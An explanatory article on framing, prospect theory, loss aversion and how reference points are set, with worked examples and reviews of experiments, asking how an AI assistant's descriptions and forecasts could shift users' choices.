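# How AI Assistants Set Reference Points and Frame Choices

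## How can the description of a choice change what a person chooses?

Framing is choosing one description from several that fit the same facts. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 in 100 die of it. The survival figure is a gain frame because it states what the patient keeps, and the mortality figure is a loss frame. Psychologists and economists have studied framing since the 1970s, mostly by giving two groups of people the same problem in different words and comparing their answers. The groups often choose differently. The framing gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of the two groups that choose the same option.

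People ask AI assistants to explain job offers, treatments and savings plans, and an assistant has to choose some wording to describe the options. Framing power is the ability to change what someone chooses by changing the description but not the facts. How strong it is depends on human psychology, and most of what researchers know about that psychology comes from experiments much older than chatbots.

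### Why descriptions should not matter

For decades the main theory of choice under risk had no place for framing. Under expected utility theory, a person assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Take an option that pays x dollars with probability p and y dollars otherwise. To a person who already owns w dollars it is worth

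p · u(w + x) + (1 − p) · u(w + y)

Including w, the person's existing wealth, reflects an assumption that *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) calls asset integration. Under this assumption, utility depends on everything the person owns after the outcome, not on the gain or loss that led there.

Under the theory, someone who values a second $1,000 less than the first will turn down a fair bet, and this caution is consistent. But she cannot consistently be cautious under one wording and bold under another, because rewording a choice doesn't change any final state. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) call this requirement description invariance in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. In an earlier article, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) compare it to a hiker's view of two mountains. If one looks taller, she does not expect the order to reverse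 when she moves to another viewpoint.

Few people dispute invariance as a standard, but it has problems as a description of behavior. As Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, expected utility theory grew out of a logical analysis of games of chance, and its founders meant it as a model of an idealized decision maker, not as a description of how people behave.

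### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. In the theory, a person first frames the choice by forming a picture of the options and their outcomes, and then evaluates the options as pictured. The formulas cover only the evaluation phase. Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1992 that no formal theory of the framing phase existed.

The evaluation starts from a reference point, the outcome a person treats as zero. Anything better counts as a gain and anything worse as a loss. If two colleagues both get a 2 percent raise, it counts as a loss for the one who had been counting on 5 percent and a gain for the one who had expected nothing. Researchers have several theories about where reference points come from, but the calculation only requires that a person has one.

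The same change feels smaller the further it is from the reference point. The step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. The second $100 gained adds less than the first, so a sure $100 seems better than an even chance of $200. The second $100 lost also hurts less than the first, so an even chance of losing $200 seems less bad than losing $100 for certain. People therefore tend to avoid risk when they see the outcomes as gains and seek it when they see them as losses.

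Loss aversion is a separate property: a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Its strength is λ (lambda), and λ = 1 means there is none. With the median estimates from 1992, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent 0.88 produces the bend, and 2.25 is λ.

Finally, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little. Combined with the curve, this produces a fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely. When the outcome is unlikely, they seek risk for gains and avoid it for losses, which fits the popularity of both lottery tickets and insurance.

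The numbers come from an experiment with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Tversky and Kahneman paid each student $25 for three one-hour sessions, whatever they chose. A computer showed a gamble beside a series of sure amounts, and Tversky and Kahneman used the students' choices to estimate which sure amount they found as good as the gamble. In further questions that mixed gains with losses, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

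One pair of questions isolates the role of the reference point. The students compared two even-chance bets and said how much larger the better outcome of one bet had to be to make up for its worse outcome being $30 lower. When the worse outcomes were losses of $20 and $50, the median answer was $62. When the researchers added $70 to every amount, so that all the outcomes became gains, the median answer dropped to $29. Adding $70 changed where the amounts stood relative to zero but kept the differences between them the same.

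### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration of framing, from the 1981 article, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read about the programs in a gain frame. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose Program A, the sure option.

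A second group, of 155, read a loss frame. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. These programs have the same outcomes as A and B, respectively, but 78 percent of this group chose the gamble, D. The share choosing the sure option fell from 72 percent in the first group to 22 percent in the second, a framing gap of 50 points. The researchers saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

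In prospect theory the wording has moved the zero. Readers of the gain frame start from 600 deaths and count lives saved. Readers of the loss frame start from no deaths and count lives lost. Putting the 1992 value function to work, and leaving probabilities unweighted, gives these scores:

- In the gain frame, saving 200 for certain scores 200^0.88, or about 106. The gamble scores one third of 600^0.88, or about 93. The sure option wins.
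- In the loss frame, 400 certain deaths score −2.25 × 195, or about −439. The gamble scores −2.25 × 186, or about −418. The gamble wins.

The reversal in the disease problem comes mainly from the curvature of the value function, not from loss aversion. The loss-aversion factor, λ = 2.25, multiplies both options in the loss frame and neither in the gain frame, so it cancels, and a person with λ = 1 would make the same two choices. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that λ cancels whenever every outcome is a loss, so it can be measured only with options that mix gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman also attributed part of the reversal to probability weighting. On their later estimates, a two-thirds chance of a loss carries a weight of only about 0.56, which makes the gamble in the loss frame even more attractive.

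### A fixed fee or a bonus contract

Loss aversion matters when an option could turn out either better or worse than the reference point. Suppose a freelance designer can take a fixed fee of $1,000 or sign a bonus contract that pays $1,150 or $900 with equal chance, an average of $1,025. An assistant could describe this offer accurately in at least three ways. It could start from the fixed fee and say that the contract may bring $150 more or $100 less. It could start from the $900 she will get in any case and say how much each option adds. Or it could start from the top payment of $1,150 and say how much each option gives up.

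If the designer adopts the reference point in the description, and takes the probabilities at face value, the value function gives the following scores.

| Reference point | Fixed fee | Bonus contract | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | Gain of $100: 57.5 | Gain of $250 or nothing: 64.4 | Contract |
| $1,000 | No change: 0 | Gain of $150 or loss of $100: −23.6 | Fixed fee |
| $1,150 | Loss of $150: −185.0 | Loss of $250 or nothing: −145.0 | Contract |

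In the middle row, a gain of $150 has a value of 82.2 and a loss of $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or −129.5. Half of each adds up to −23.6, so she refuses. If λ were 1, the sum would be +12.3 and she would sign. λ doesn't affect her choice in the other two rows, because one contains no losses and the other contains only losses. So here, unlike in the disease problem, loss aversion causes the reversal. When she counts from $1,000, she refuses the contract only if λ is above about 1.43.

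The result for the contract counted from $900 is less secure than the others. On the 1992 estimates, an even chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.42 instead of 0.5. With that correction, the contract scores about 54, below the fixed fee's 57.5, and she turns it down. She still refuses the contract when it is counted from $1,000 and accepts it when it is counted from $1,150, so the description still changes her choice.

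### Kinds of framing

Both cases are examples of risky-choice framing, in which the wording affects whether people choose a safe option or a gamble. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes it from two other kinds of framing, and this distinction explains a good deal of the apparent disagreement in the literature.

In attribute framing, the wording changes how people rate a single feature. Ground beef that is 80 percent lean sounds better than ground beef that is 20 percent fat. Prospect theory explains little here because the options do not differ in risk. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that most researchers favor a simpler explanation, that a positive label brings positive associations to mind.

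Goal framing concerns messages that urge people to do something. A pension provider might write that employees who enroll will receive their employer's contribution, or that those who do not enroll will miss it. Both versions recommend the same act, but people who give practical advice often assume that the loss version persuades more people.

Political scientists also use "framing" more loosely, for descriptions that draw attention to different considerations. For example, aid to the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as a burden on the budget. These descriptions are not equivalent, so a person who responds differently to them does not violate the principle of invariance. In a count that Kühberger cites, about 60 percent of the 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 studied this emphasis framing, and about 20 percent studied equivalent descriptions. A general claim that "framing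 works" may therefore rest on evidence about emphasis framing rather than equivalent descriptions.

### How well framing effects hold up

Risky-choice framing is among the more reliable findings in psychology, though the effect is usually smaller than the original gap of 50 points. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modeled on the disease problem, 63 percent of people chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied nearly everything about the problem, including the probabilities, the size of the stakes, the order of the options and whether human lives, money, animals or crops were at risk. The gap averaged about 26 points and appeared under almost every variation.

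Selective publication does not seem to explain this effect. Kühberger and a colleague corrected for it in a 2018 meta-analysis and found an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, larger than the uncorrected 0.31 from his first review twenty years earlier. The Many Labs project, which pooled all its laboratories' results regardless of outcome, found an effect of 0.60. That is roughly the effect one would see if a change of frame raised the share of people choosing an option from 36 to 64 percent. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of similar size.

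In most of these experiments, each person sees only one frame, so researchers cannot tell whose choices depended on the wording. A gap of 26 points means that the wording determined the choice of at least about one person in four, but most people could still have chosen the same option under either frame.

There is less evidence for the other kinds of framing. Kühberger regards attribute framing as probably reliable, but knows of only one meta-analysis, on food, in which positive wording strongly improved people's attitudes (by 0.82 standard deviations) but barely changed their intentions (0.05). The evidence for goal framing is weaker, and gives only weak support to the common advice to stress what people stand to lose. Meta-analyses find that goal framing has an effect on persuasion of around 0.10 standard deviations or none at all. A review of 24 randomized trials on cancer prevention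 and screening found that loss-framed messages improved screening behavior somewhat in the short run but had no effect on intentions.

The framing effect in the disease problem depends partly on what the sure option leaves out. That option states either that 200 people will be saved or that 400 will die, while the gamble states both of its possible outcomes. When James Druckman (2001) completed the sure option, so that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared. A description that includes both the gain and the loss is called a dual frame. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses* tests 81 variants of the problem on samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual effect can grow, disappear or reverse, depending on whether the options mention only the positive side, only the negative side or both. Incomplete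 descriptions therefore account for part of the effect that textbooks attribute to gains and losses alone, and some researchers argue that readers draw information from what a speaker leaves out.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Pooling the countries, they replicated 94 percent of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts between items, usually with smaller effects than in 1979. The weakest results concerned the reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk among gains to seeking it among losses. In one contrast, people were indifferent between the options for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to switch. The standard explanation of the disease problem relies on this switch, so the framing effect currently looks better supported than its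 explanation.

### The dispute over loss aversion

Researchers still disagree about whether losses weigh more than gains, and the replication by Ruggeri and colleagues did not settle the question. The figure of 2.25 comes from a study of 25 students, yet economists were still using it to simulate financial markets almost thirty years later.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest check, with 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. It finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The raw estimates vary widely. The working paper reports that about 94 percent of them exceed 1 and that their median is 1.69, which is lower than the mean because a few very high values pull the mean up.

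Narrower reviews give lower figures. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) reanalyzed the raw data from 17 articles on bets that mix gains and losses and estimated λ at 1.31. A 2014 review of consumers' brand choices put it at 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences among the studies. These differences are large enough to change the designer's decision about the bonus contract. Her tipping point is a λ of 1.43, so she signs at 1.31 and refuses at 1.955.

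The sceptics question the evidence for loss aversion as well as its estimated size. David Gal and Derek Rucker, who both study marketing, argue that much of this evidence has other explanations. In a famous experiment, people who were given a mug wanted more money to part with it than others would pay to get one. Loss aversion and inertia can both explain this result. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Gal ran a version of the experiment as a graduate student in 2003 and came to suspect that people did not care much about the mug either way and left things as they were. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, finds the evidence from risky bets somewhat better, but thinks it shows an effect that depends on what counts as the status quo and whether the stakes are material.

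Other experiments suggest that loss aversion depends on the range of bets people are offered. Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when the possible gains in a series of bets ran up to $40 and the losses only to $20. It disappeared when gains and losses covered the same range. In the first case, a $20 loss was the largest possible loss, while a $20 gain was near the middle of the range of gains. This suggests that some experiments produced loss aversion through their choice of bets.

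Defenders of loss aversion accept much of this but reject the conclusion. Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann (2020) replied that some conditions strengthen or weaken loss aversion, but that reports of its death are "greatly exaggerated". According to the replication record in FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced their results with the original method, but found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies with 2,001 people, which presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

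The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. An average λ well above 1, meaning that losses weigh considerably more than equal gains, is hard to dismiss when the stakes matter to the person choosing. For a few dollars there may be no loss aversion at all, so arguments that use it to explain small purchases are weak.

Although people are loss-averse on average, some are gain-seeking, meaning they weigh gains more heavily than equal losses (λ below 1). About a quarter of participants in college-age laboratory samples are gain-seeking, and the share in the wider population appears to be higher. If the designer is gain-seeking and takes the probabilities at face value, she will prefer the bonus contract from all three reference points, so the description won't change her choice.

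## What sets a person's reference point?

Whether the designer in the fee example signs depends on her reference point, so predicting her choice requires a rule for finding it. Prospect theory does not supply one. Most early applications assumed that the reference point is the status quo, meaning whatever people have now. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) explain in *Reference Points and Effort Provision* that the question needs an answer from evidence, because a researcher who can pick a new reference point for each case can make the theory fit almost any behavior.

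### The rival rules

Suppose an employee earns $50,000 a year. She has been expecting a raise to $60,000, her personal target is $65,000, and colleagues in the same job earn $55,000. Her employer now offers her $57,000.

If she counts from the status quo, she has gained $7,000. Her expectations don't matter under this rule, so someone who never hoped for a raise should react the same way. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, find the rule even less convincing for things nobody owns. Someone who misses a concert she was looking forward to has the same possessions as someone who never planned to go, but only the first person is disappointed.

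With an expectation-based reference point, the same offer is a loss of $3,000. This theory predicts that people will choose differently if their expectations change while their possessions stay the same. It also explains much of the older evidence, such as mug owners' reluctance to part with their mugs, which researchers call the endowment effect. People who receive a mug in a laboratory presumably expect to take it home, so their expectations match the status quo. In markets, the two can differ. A shopkeeper expects to sell her stock, so she does not experience each sale as a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin interpret a 2003 field experiment by John List in the same way. In that experiment, inexperienced collectors of sports cards showed the endowment effect, while experienced traders showed little of it.

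Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu proposed in 1999 that goals can also be reference points. Measured against her target, the employee is $8,000 short. A person can aim for more than she expects, so her goal and her expectation can give different reference points. If goals are reference points, people should push hard just before reaching one and ease off just after. Marathon runners seem to do this. In 2017 Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow, Devin Pope and George Wu analyzed almost ten million finishing times and found that they bunch just under round numbers such as four hours. This is good evidence that a number can work as a reference point even when there is no prize for reaching it. It is weaker evidence that goals, rather than expectations, set the reference point, because a runner who trains for a four-hour marathon probably also expects to run one. Some theorists have derived the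 effect of goals from expectations, on the view that setting a goal changes what a person expects of herself.

People also compare themselves with others. The employee is $2,000 ahead of her colleagues, and if they all got a raise, she would fall behind even though her own pay hadn't changed. David Card and three colleagues tested this in 2012 by telling some University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's pay. Those who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied, while those who earned more became no happier. Loss aversion would produce this asymmetry, although the study measured satisfaction and job-search plans, not choices between safe and risky options.

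Under a more technical rule, MaxMin, a person compares the worst outcome of each option and takes the best of these as her reference point, which is the most she can be sure of getting. The designer's worst outcome is $1,000 with the fixed fee and $900 with the bonus contract, so her reference point is $1,000. The rule's distinctive prediction is that an option can affect her reference point even if she doesn't choose it. If the client withdrew the fixed fee, her reference point would drop to $900, and the contract's $900 payment would no longer be a loss.

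Finally, a person may use several reference points at once. The employee could be pleased about the $7,000 and disappointed about the missing $3,000. If so, a change in expectations should still affect behavior, but less than a theory based on expectations alone would predict. This possibility is hard to refute, since some mixture of reference points will fit most data.

### The Kőszegi–Rabin model

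Kőszegi and Rabin turned the idea about expectations into a theory precise enough to test, and most later experiments are tests of it. In their model, a person's utility is

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what she gets and r is what she compares it with. The term m(c) is consumption utility, the ordinary value of the outcome. The term with μ (mu) is gain–loss utility, the pleasure or pain of doing better or worse than r. In the simplest version, a gain of x adds ηx and a loss of x subtracts ηλx. The number η (eta) is the weight she gives gains and losses relative to the outcome itself. She compares each kind of good separately, so buying shoes can count as a gain of shoes and a loss of money.

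Because a gain and an equal loss change consumption utility by the same amount, a person's overall loss aversion is lower than λ. With η = 1 and λ = 2, unexpectedly gaining a dollar adds 2 units of utility and unexpectedly losing one subtracts 3, a ratio of 1.5. The λ in this model is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.25 of prospect theory.

People are rarely certain about the future, so the reference point in this model is a probability distribution. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 but receives $50 compares the $50 with both amounts and weights each comparison by its probability. With η = 1 and λ = 2, and each dollar worth one unit, the money itself gives her 50 units. The gain over $0 adds half of 50, or 25. The $50 shortfall from $100 counts double, so it subtracts half of 100, or 50. Her total is 25, although the same $50 would have been worth 50 to her if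 she had expected exactly $50. Kőszegi and Rabin said they knew of no evidence on whether disappointment outweighs relief in such cases.

Older theories of disappointment reduce the expected outcomes to one number, such as their average. In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) tested this approach against the idea that a gamble can itself be a reference point. If it can, people who start from a gamble should be more willing to bear risk than people who start from a sure amount. His subjects were close to neutral about risk when the gamble stayed fixed and the sure amount varied, but much more cautious when the sure amount stayed fixed and the gamble varied.

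The model still needs an account of where expectations come from. The problem is circular, because what a person expects depends on what she plans to do, and what she wants to do depends on what she expects. Kőszegi and Rabin resolve this with a personal equilibrium, a plan that a person would still want to carry out once she had come to expect it.

In their example, a shopper is looking at a pair of shoes worth $100 to her, with η = 1 and λ = 2 as before. If she expects to go home without them, paying feels like a loss, and she buys only if the price is below about $67. If she expects to buy them, going home without them feels like a loss, and she will pay up to $150. At any price between $67 and $150, both plans are personal equilibria, because she will follow through on whichever one she expected. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that a person who can choose among such plans will pick the one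 that makes her best off overall, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. This shopper would plan to buy at any price up to $100, as standard economics predicts.

Loss aversion therefore does not affect the preferred plan when everything is certain, but it does when there is uncertainty. Suppose the shopper thought the shoes were equally likely to be free or far too expensive, and she then finds a price in between. She will pay up to about $83 because she half expected to own them, compared with $67 if she had expected to go without. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. A comparison effect works in the opposite direction, because a high price seems worse to a shopper who expected a lower one. A shopper who was sure of paying $60 will pay up to $120, but one who was sure of paying $30 will pay only up to $110.

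Car dealers sometimes exploit attachment with a trick called the lowball. They quote a very low price, let the customer get used to the idea of owning the car, and then raise the price. According to the model, the trick can backfire if the new price looks too bad compared with the old one.

In the theory, the reference point depends on the expectations a person held in the recent past, from the time she first focused on the decision until shortly before the outcome. Someone who has long expected $100, and learns five minutes beforehand that it isn't coming, revises her belief at once but still experiences a loss. The theory is vague about how long a new belief takes to become a new reference point. This is a matter of judgment, and several of the experiments turned out to depend on it.

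### Mugs, pens and the chance to trade

To separate expectations from the status quo, an experimenter has to change what people expect without changing what they have. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, did this by giving people a mug and varying the chance that they could later swap it for a pen. Everyone owned a mug, but only people with a small chance of trading had much reason to expect to keep it. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reviews the version that Ericson and Fuster preferred, in which a coin toss set each of 45 subjects' chance of trading at 10 or 90 percent. When trade was unlikely, 77 percent chose to keep the mug, compared with 43 percent when it was likely.

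That is a large effect from a small sample, and an earlier version with 63 subjects had produced the opposite result. In that version, 38 percent kept the mug when trade was unlikely and 71 percent when it was likely. The main difference was that the earlier subjects did not know that chance had set their odds of being able to trade. A person who learns that she probably can't trade may then suspect that she is stuck with the worse item. This explanation is plausible, but it also means a small detail of the instructions reversed the finding.

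Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, designed an experiment that treats the mug and the pen alike except for how likely each person is to end up with them. In the later versions, a coin toss gave each person one of the two items. People tended to keep the item they were given, but expecting more strongly to keep it did not make them more likely to do so. In one of the experiments, when trade was likely, the share choosing the mug was 31 points higher among people who had received a mug than among those who had received a pen. When trade was unlikely, the difference was 11 points, although the theory predicts an attachment at least as strong. The change was not statistically significant, but with 560 participants overall, Heffetz and List could rule out an effect as large as the 34 points in Ericson and Fuster's preferred version.

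Heffetz later suggested that these results might differ because the odds had sunk in more in one set of experiments than in the other, even though participants in both knew them. Ericson and Fuster's subjects had heard the instructions read aloud and seen them in pictures, while Heffetz and List had given theirs only printed text. So Heffetz had some participants roll a die 18 times and color a box after each roll, to give them a feel for the odds that their choice would count. A control group did the same exercise with odd and even numbers, which had no bearing on their choice.

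He then pooled his data with the earlier experiments, for a total of 822 people. Among those who had practiced with the relevant odds, the endowment effect was 2 points when trade was likely and 20 points when it was unlikely, as the theory predicts. Among the others, it was 21 points when trade was likely and 7 when it was unlikely. The difference between these two patterns had a p-value of 0.02, which Heffetz treats as only suggestive. If he is right, a person can understand a probability and still not use it as a reference point.

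### Working toward a fixed payment

Abeler and colleagues tested expectations with a dull job. Students in Bonn counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes. One envelope paid 20 cents for every table completed, and the other paid a fixed amount, which was €3 for half of the 120 students and €7 for the rest. They opened the envelope only after they stopped working.

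According to standard economics, the fixed payment should not affect how long a person works, because working longer does not increase it. The status quo rule gives the same answer. The expectations model predicts otherwise, because a student whose earnings differ from the fixed payment risks the disappointment of drawing the envelope with less money. With η = 1 and λ = 2, another table is worth 15 cents to her while her earnings are below the fixed payment. She has a 50% chance of receiving the 20 cents for the table, which is worth 10 cents on average, and reducing the potential disappointment is worth another 5 cents. Once her earnings pass the fixed payment, each table increases the potential disappointment, so its value drops to 5 cents. Many students should therefore stop when their earnings equal the fixed payment.

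That is roughly what happened. Students stopped at €7.37 on average when the fixed payment was €3 and at €9.22 when it was €7. Stopping at exactly €3 was more common in the €3 group (15 percent, compared with 1.7 percent in the €7 group), and stopping at exactly €7 was more common in the €7 group (16.7 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the €3 group).

The students might have stopped at €3 only because the instructions kept mentioning that number. Abeler and colleagues checked this with two more groups of 60. For one group, they rewrote the cards as "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros". The two payments were still equal at €3 of earnings, but the number 3 never appeared, and 13.3 percent of these students stopped at €3. The other group saw the number 3 as often as before, but received their earnings in any case and might get €3 on top, so stopping at €3 did not protect them from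 a loss. Only 3.3 percent stopped there. Students who were more loss-averse in a separate set of gambles also stopped closer to the fixed payment.

Later work weakened the case. Heffetz points out that no student knew about the other group's payment, so a student who saw €7 on the card may have taken it as a hint about how much work the experimenters considered normal. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 318 people, the effect was about a third of its original size and no longer statistically significant.

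Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, found a more serious problem. Three of their groups faced the same two possible fixed payments, $0 and $14, so people could not infer different things from the amounts. Only the chance of getting the $14 varied: one in eight, two in eight or three in eight. If expectations set the reference point, effort should have risen with the chance of getting the $14. Instead, it fell sharply at two in eight, then recovered at three in eight to slightly above its level at one in eight. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this pattern, and when he added his sinking-in exercises to two experiments of this type, they made no significant difference.

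Such results are compatible with the weaker form of the theory, in which people may settle on any personal equilibrium, not necessarily the one they prefer. Effort could then go up, go down or stay the same, so this form is not much help in predicting the effect of a particular description.

### People who react in opposite directions

All these tests assume that everyone is loss-averse. A gain-seeking person, with λ below 1, should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from a loss-averse one, so a group that contains both types may show no average response. *Randomizing Endowments* (Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, 2019) found only tentative support for the expectations model among 930 people, and its results changed with small details of the design. Two of these researchers then worked on *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette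 and colleagues, 2026), which measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before testing the theory.

In an exchange experiment in Bonn, 1,024 people first received one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and said how much they liked each. Those who strongly favored the object they had received counted as more loss-averse. Everyone then received one of two different objects and decided whether to swap it for the other. Some made an ordinary choice. The others faced a 50 percent chance that the experimenter would swap the object whatever they decided, so if they tried to keep it, they were equally likely to end up with either object. A loss-averse person dislikes this gamble because whichever object she gets, she misses the other, and she can avoid it by agreeing to swap. A gain-seeking person should enjoy the gamble and swap less often.

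The threat of a forced swap had no effect on average, with 38 percent of people swapping in both conditions. But it made people with a low λ less willing to trade and people with a high λ more willing, and each additional point of λ changed the effect by about 22 percentage points. These opposite reactions cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have concluded that expectations do not matter.

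The second experiment again used paid work, and 500 people in San Diego transcribed blurry Greek letters. In both conditions they had a 50 percent chance of being paid by the piece. Otherwise they received either $20 or nothing, regardless of their work. Raising the chance of the $20 from 5 to 45 percent increased the amount of work people agreed to do by roughly 26 percent, and the increase was larger for those with a higher λ.

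These are the best tests of the expectations model so far, and they make it hard to defend the status quo as the only reference point. If people judged outcomes only against what they already had, a change in the odds would not affect their choices, let alone affect loss-averse and gain-seeking people differently. But the results fit the model only loosely. Gain-seeking people should have worked less when the $20 became more likely, and they worked slightly more. In the exchange experiment, the reaction changed direction at a λ of about 1.5 rather than the predicted 1. Campos-Mercade and colleagues take this as a sign that other influences, possibly including the status quo, operate alongside expectations.

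They also found that a person's λ in one setting poorly predicts her λ in another. The measure from the transcription task correlated at only 0.09 with a measure from money gambles, and the gambles did not predict who would respond to the change in expectations. A person's answers to a short quiz about bets therefore can't be used to predict how she will react to a disappointing job offer.

### Inferring the rule from people's choices

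In *Searching for the reference point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) had people choose between gambles with payoffs as high as a week's salary, without trying to change their expectations. They built a statistical model that contains the main rival rules for setting a reference point as special cases. The model estimates the probability that each person uses each rule, separately from how loss-averse she is. The most common reference points were the status quo and MaxMin, which is the highest payoff a person can be sure of getting. There was little support for expectations as the reference point.

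The two kinds of study ask people to do different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2026 experiments. Someone who chooses between two gambles straight away has had no time to get used to any outcome, and she can easily see her current position and the amount she can be sure of. The subjects of Campos-Mercade and colleagues also had little time, but the experimenters deliberately drew their attention to the odds. People may well use whichever reference point is most prominent when they decide. No experiment has yet tested all the rules against each other, and most of these tests leave out goals and other people's outcomes.

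### What a presenter can change

If recent expectations alone set the reference point, changing only the wording of a choice would have little effect. Both versions of the disease problem give a reader the same beliefs about what will happen, so her reference point should be the same in both. But people's choices differ between the two versions, which implies that they also take reference points directly from the wording, or else treat it as a hint about what to expect.

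The simplest way for a presenter to shift someone's reference point is therefore to choose which baseline to name. Even when there is a status quo, the presenter has a choice, since an insurer can accurately compare a new premium with either last year's premium or the higher price it first quoted. Under MaxMin, a presenter can also choose which guaranteed amount to show beside a risky one. The designer measures gains and losses from $1,000 if she sees the fixed fee next to the contract, and from $900 if she sees only the contract. But leaving out the fixed fee goes beyond framing, because it hides a fact from her.

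If people judge outcomes against goals, someone presenting a choice can shift their reference point by suggesting a goal. A saver who has put aside $9,000 may see a $9,000 gain until somebody suggests a target of $10,000, and then see a $1,000 shortfall. Choosing a comparison group gives the presenter even more freedom, because the same salary can be above the median for a city and below the median for an occupation. There is fairly good evidence that goals and comparisons affect effort and satisfaction. It is less clear how much a goal or comparison group picked by someone else changes a choice between a safe option and a risky one.

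Because expectations can set a person's reference point, a presenter can shift it by giving a forecast. Unlike a change of wording, a forecast adds a claim about the world that can turn out to be wrong. People also seem to need time or repetition before they judge outcomes against a forecast, so an estimate someone has had for weeks should affect them more than one that arrives with the decision. An accountant who tells a client in March to expect a $1,200 tax refund sets her up to experience a $900 refund in May as a $300 loss.

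## Can an AI forecast become the point from which a user counts losses?

People ask AI assistants for forecasts like the accountant's, such as what a house will sell for, what a job will pay, when a parcel will arrive, or what grade an essay will get. A forecast can turn a later outcome into a loss only if the user believes it, the belief becomes her reference point, and she judges the outcome against it. Researchers have tested each step, mostly with forecasts from betting markets, phone systems and property websites. This evidence suggests, but does not directly show, that a chatbot's forecast would have the same effect.

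Suppose the freelance designer asks an assistant what a client will pay, and the client pays $1,000. For simplicity, assume each dollar paid is worth one unit. Each dollar above the forecast adds one more unit, and each dollar short of it subtracts 2.25 units.

- After a forecast of $1,100, the fee is worth 1,000 − 2.25 × 100 = 775.
- After a forecast of $950, it is worth 1,000 + 50 = 1,050.

She receives the same money in both cases. The gap depends on λ, and at the lower estimate of 1.31 the first figure would be 869.

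### Where forecasts act as reference points

The best-known field evidence comes from American football. *Family Violence and Football* (Card and Dahl, 2010) used the betting market's predicted margin for each game to measure local fans' expectations. It matched 866 Sunday games played by six teams with reports from more than 750 police agencies. When the home team lost a game it was predicted to win by at least four points, reports of men's violence against their wives and girlfriends at home rose by about 10 percent. Losses in games that were expected to be close had no significant effect, which suggests that expectations matter. Unexpected wins had no significant effect either, and this difference between wins and losses fits loss aversion.

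The study uses betting odds as a proxy for fans' expectations, which may have come from following the team all season. It therefore supports the claim that people feel losses relative to what they expected, but not the claim that a forecast shapes those expectations.

Telephone queues are closer to the case of an assistant, because callers hear the forecast. Webb, Yu and Bretthauer (2020), in *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time*, found that each extra minute past the announced waiting time raised the rate at which callers hung up by as much as 52 percent, while an extra minute still to go lowered the rate by much less. At two call centers of an Israeli bank, Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2021), in *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements*, found that callers were loss-averse about long waits whether or not they heard an announcement. Accurate announcements seemed to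 change the wait callers expected, and so their reference point. The researchers had to infer those reference points from a model of when callers gave up.

Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, tested most of the chain in one experiment on pay. They recruited 1,632 people in Great Britain who take paid research studies on the website Prolific. Randomly assigned information shifted what these workers expected to earn. The workers then searched grids for emojis at pay rates that varied around the amount they expected. Pay below expectations affected their effort about twice as much as pay above expectations. Their reference point remained the expectation they had stated at the start, regardless of what earlier rounds had paid.

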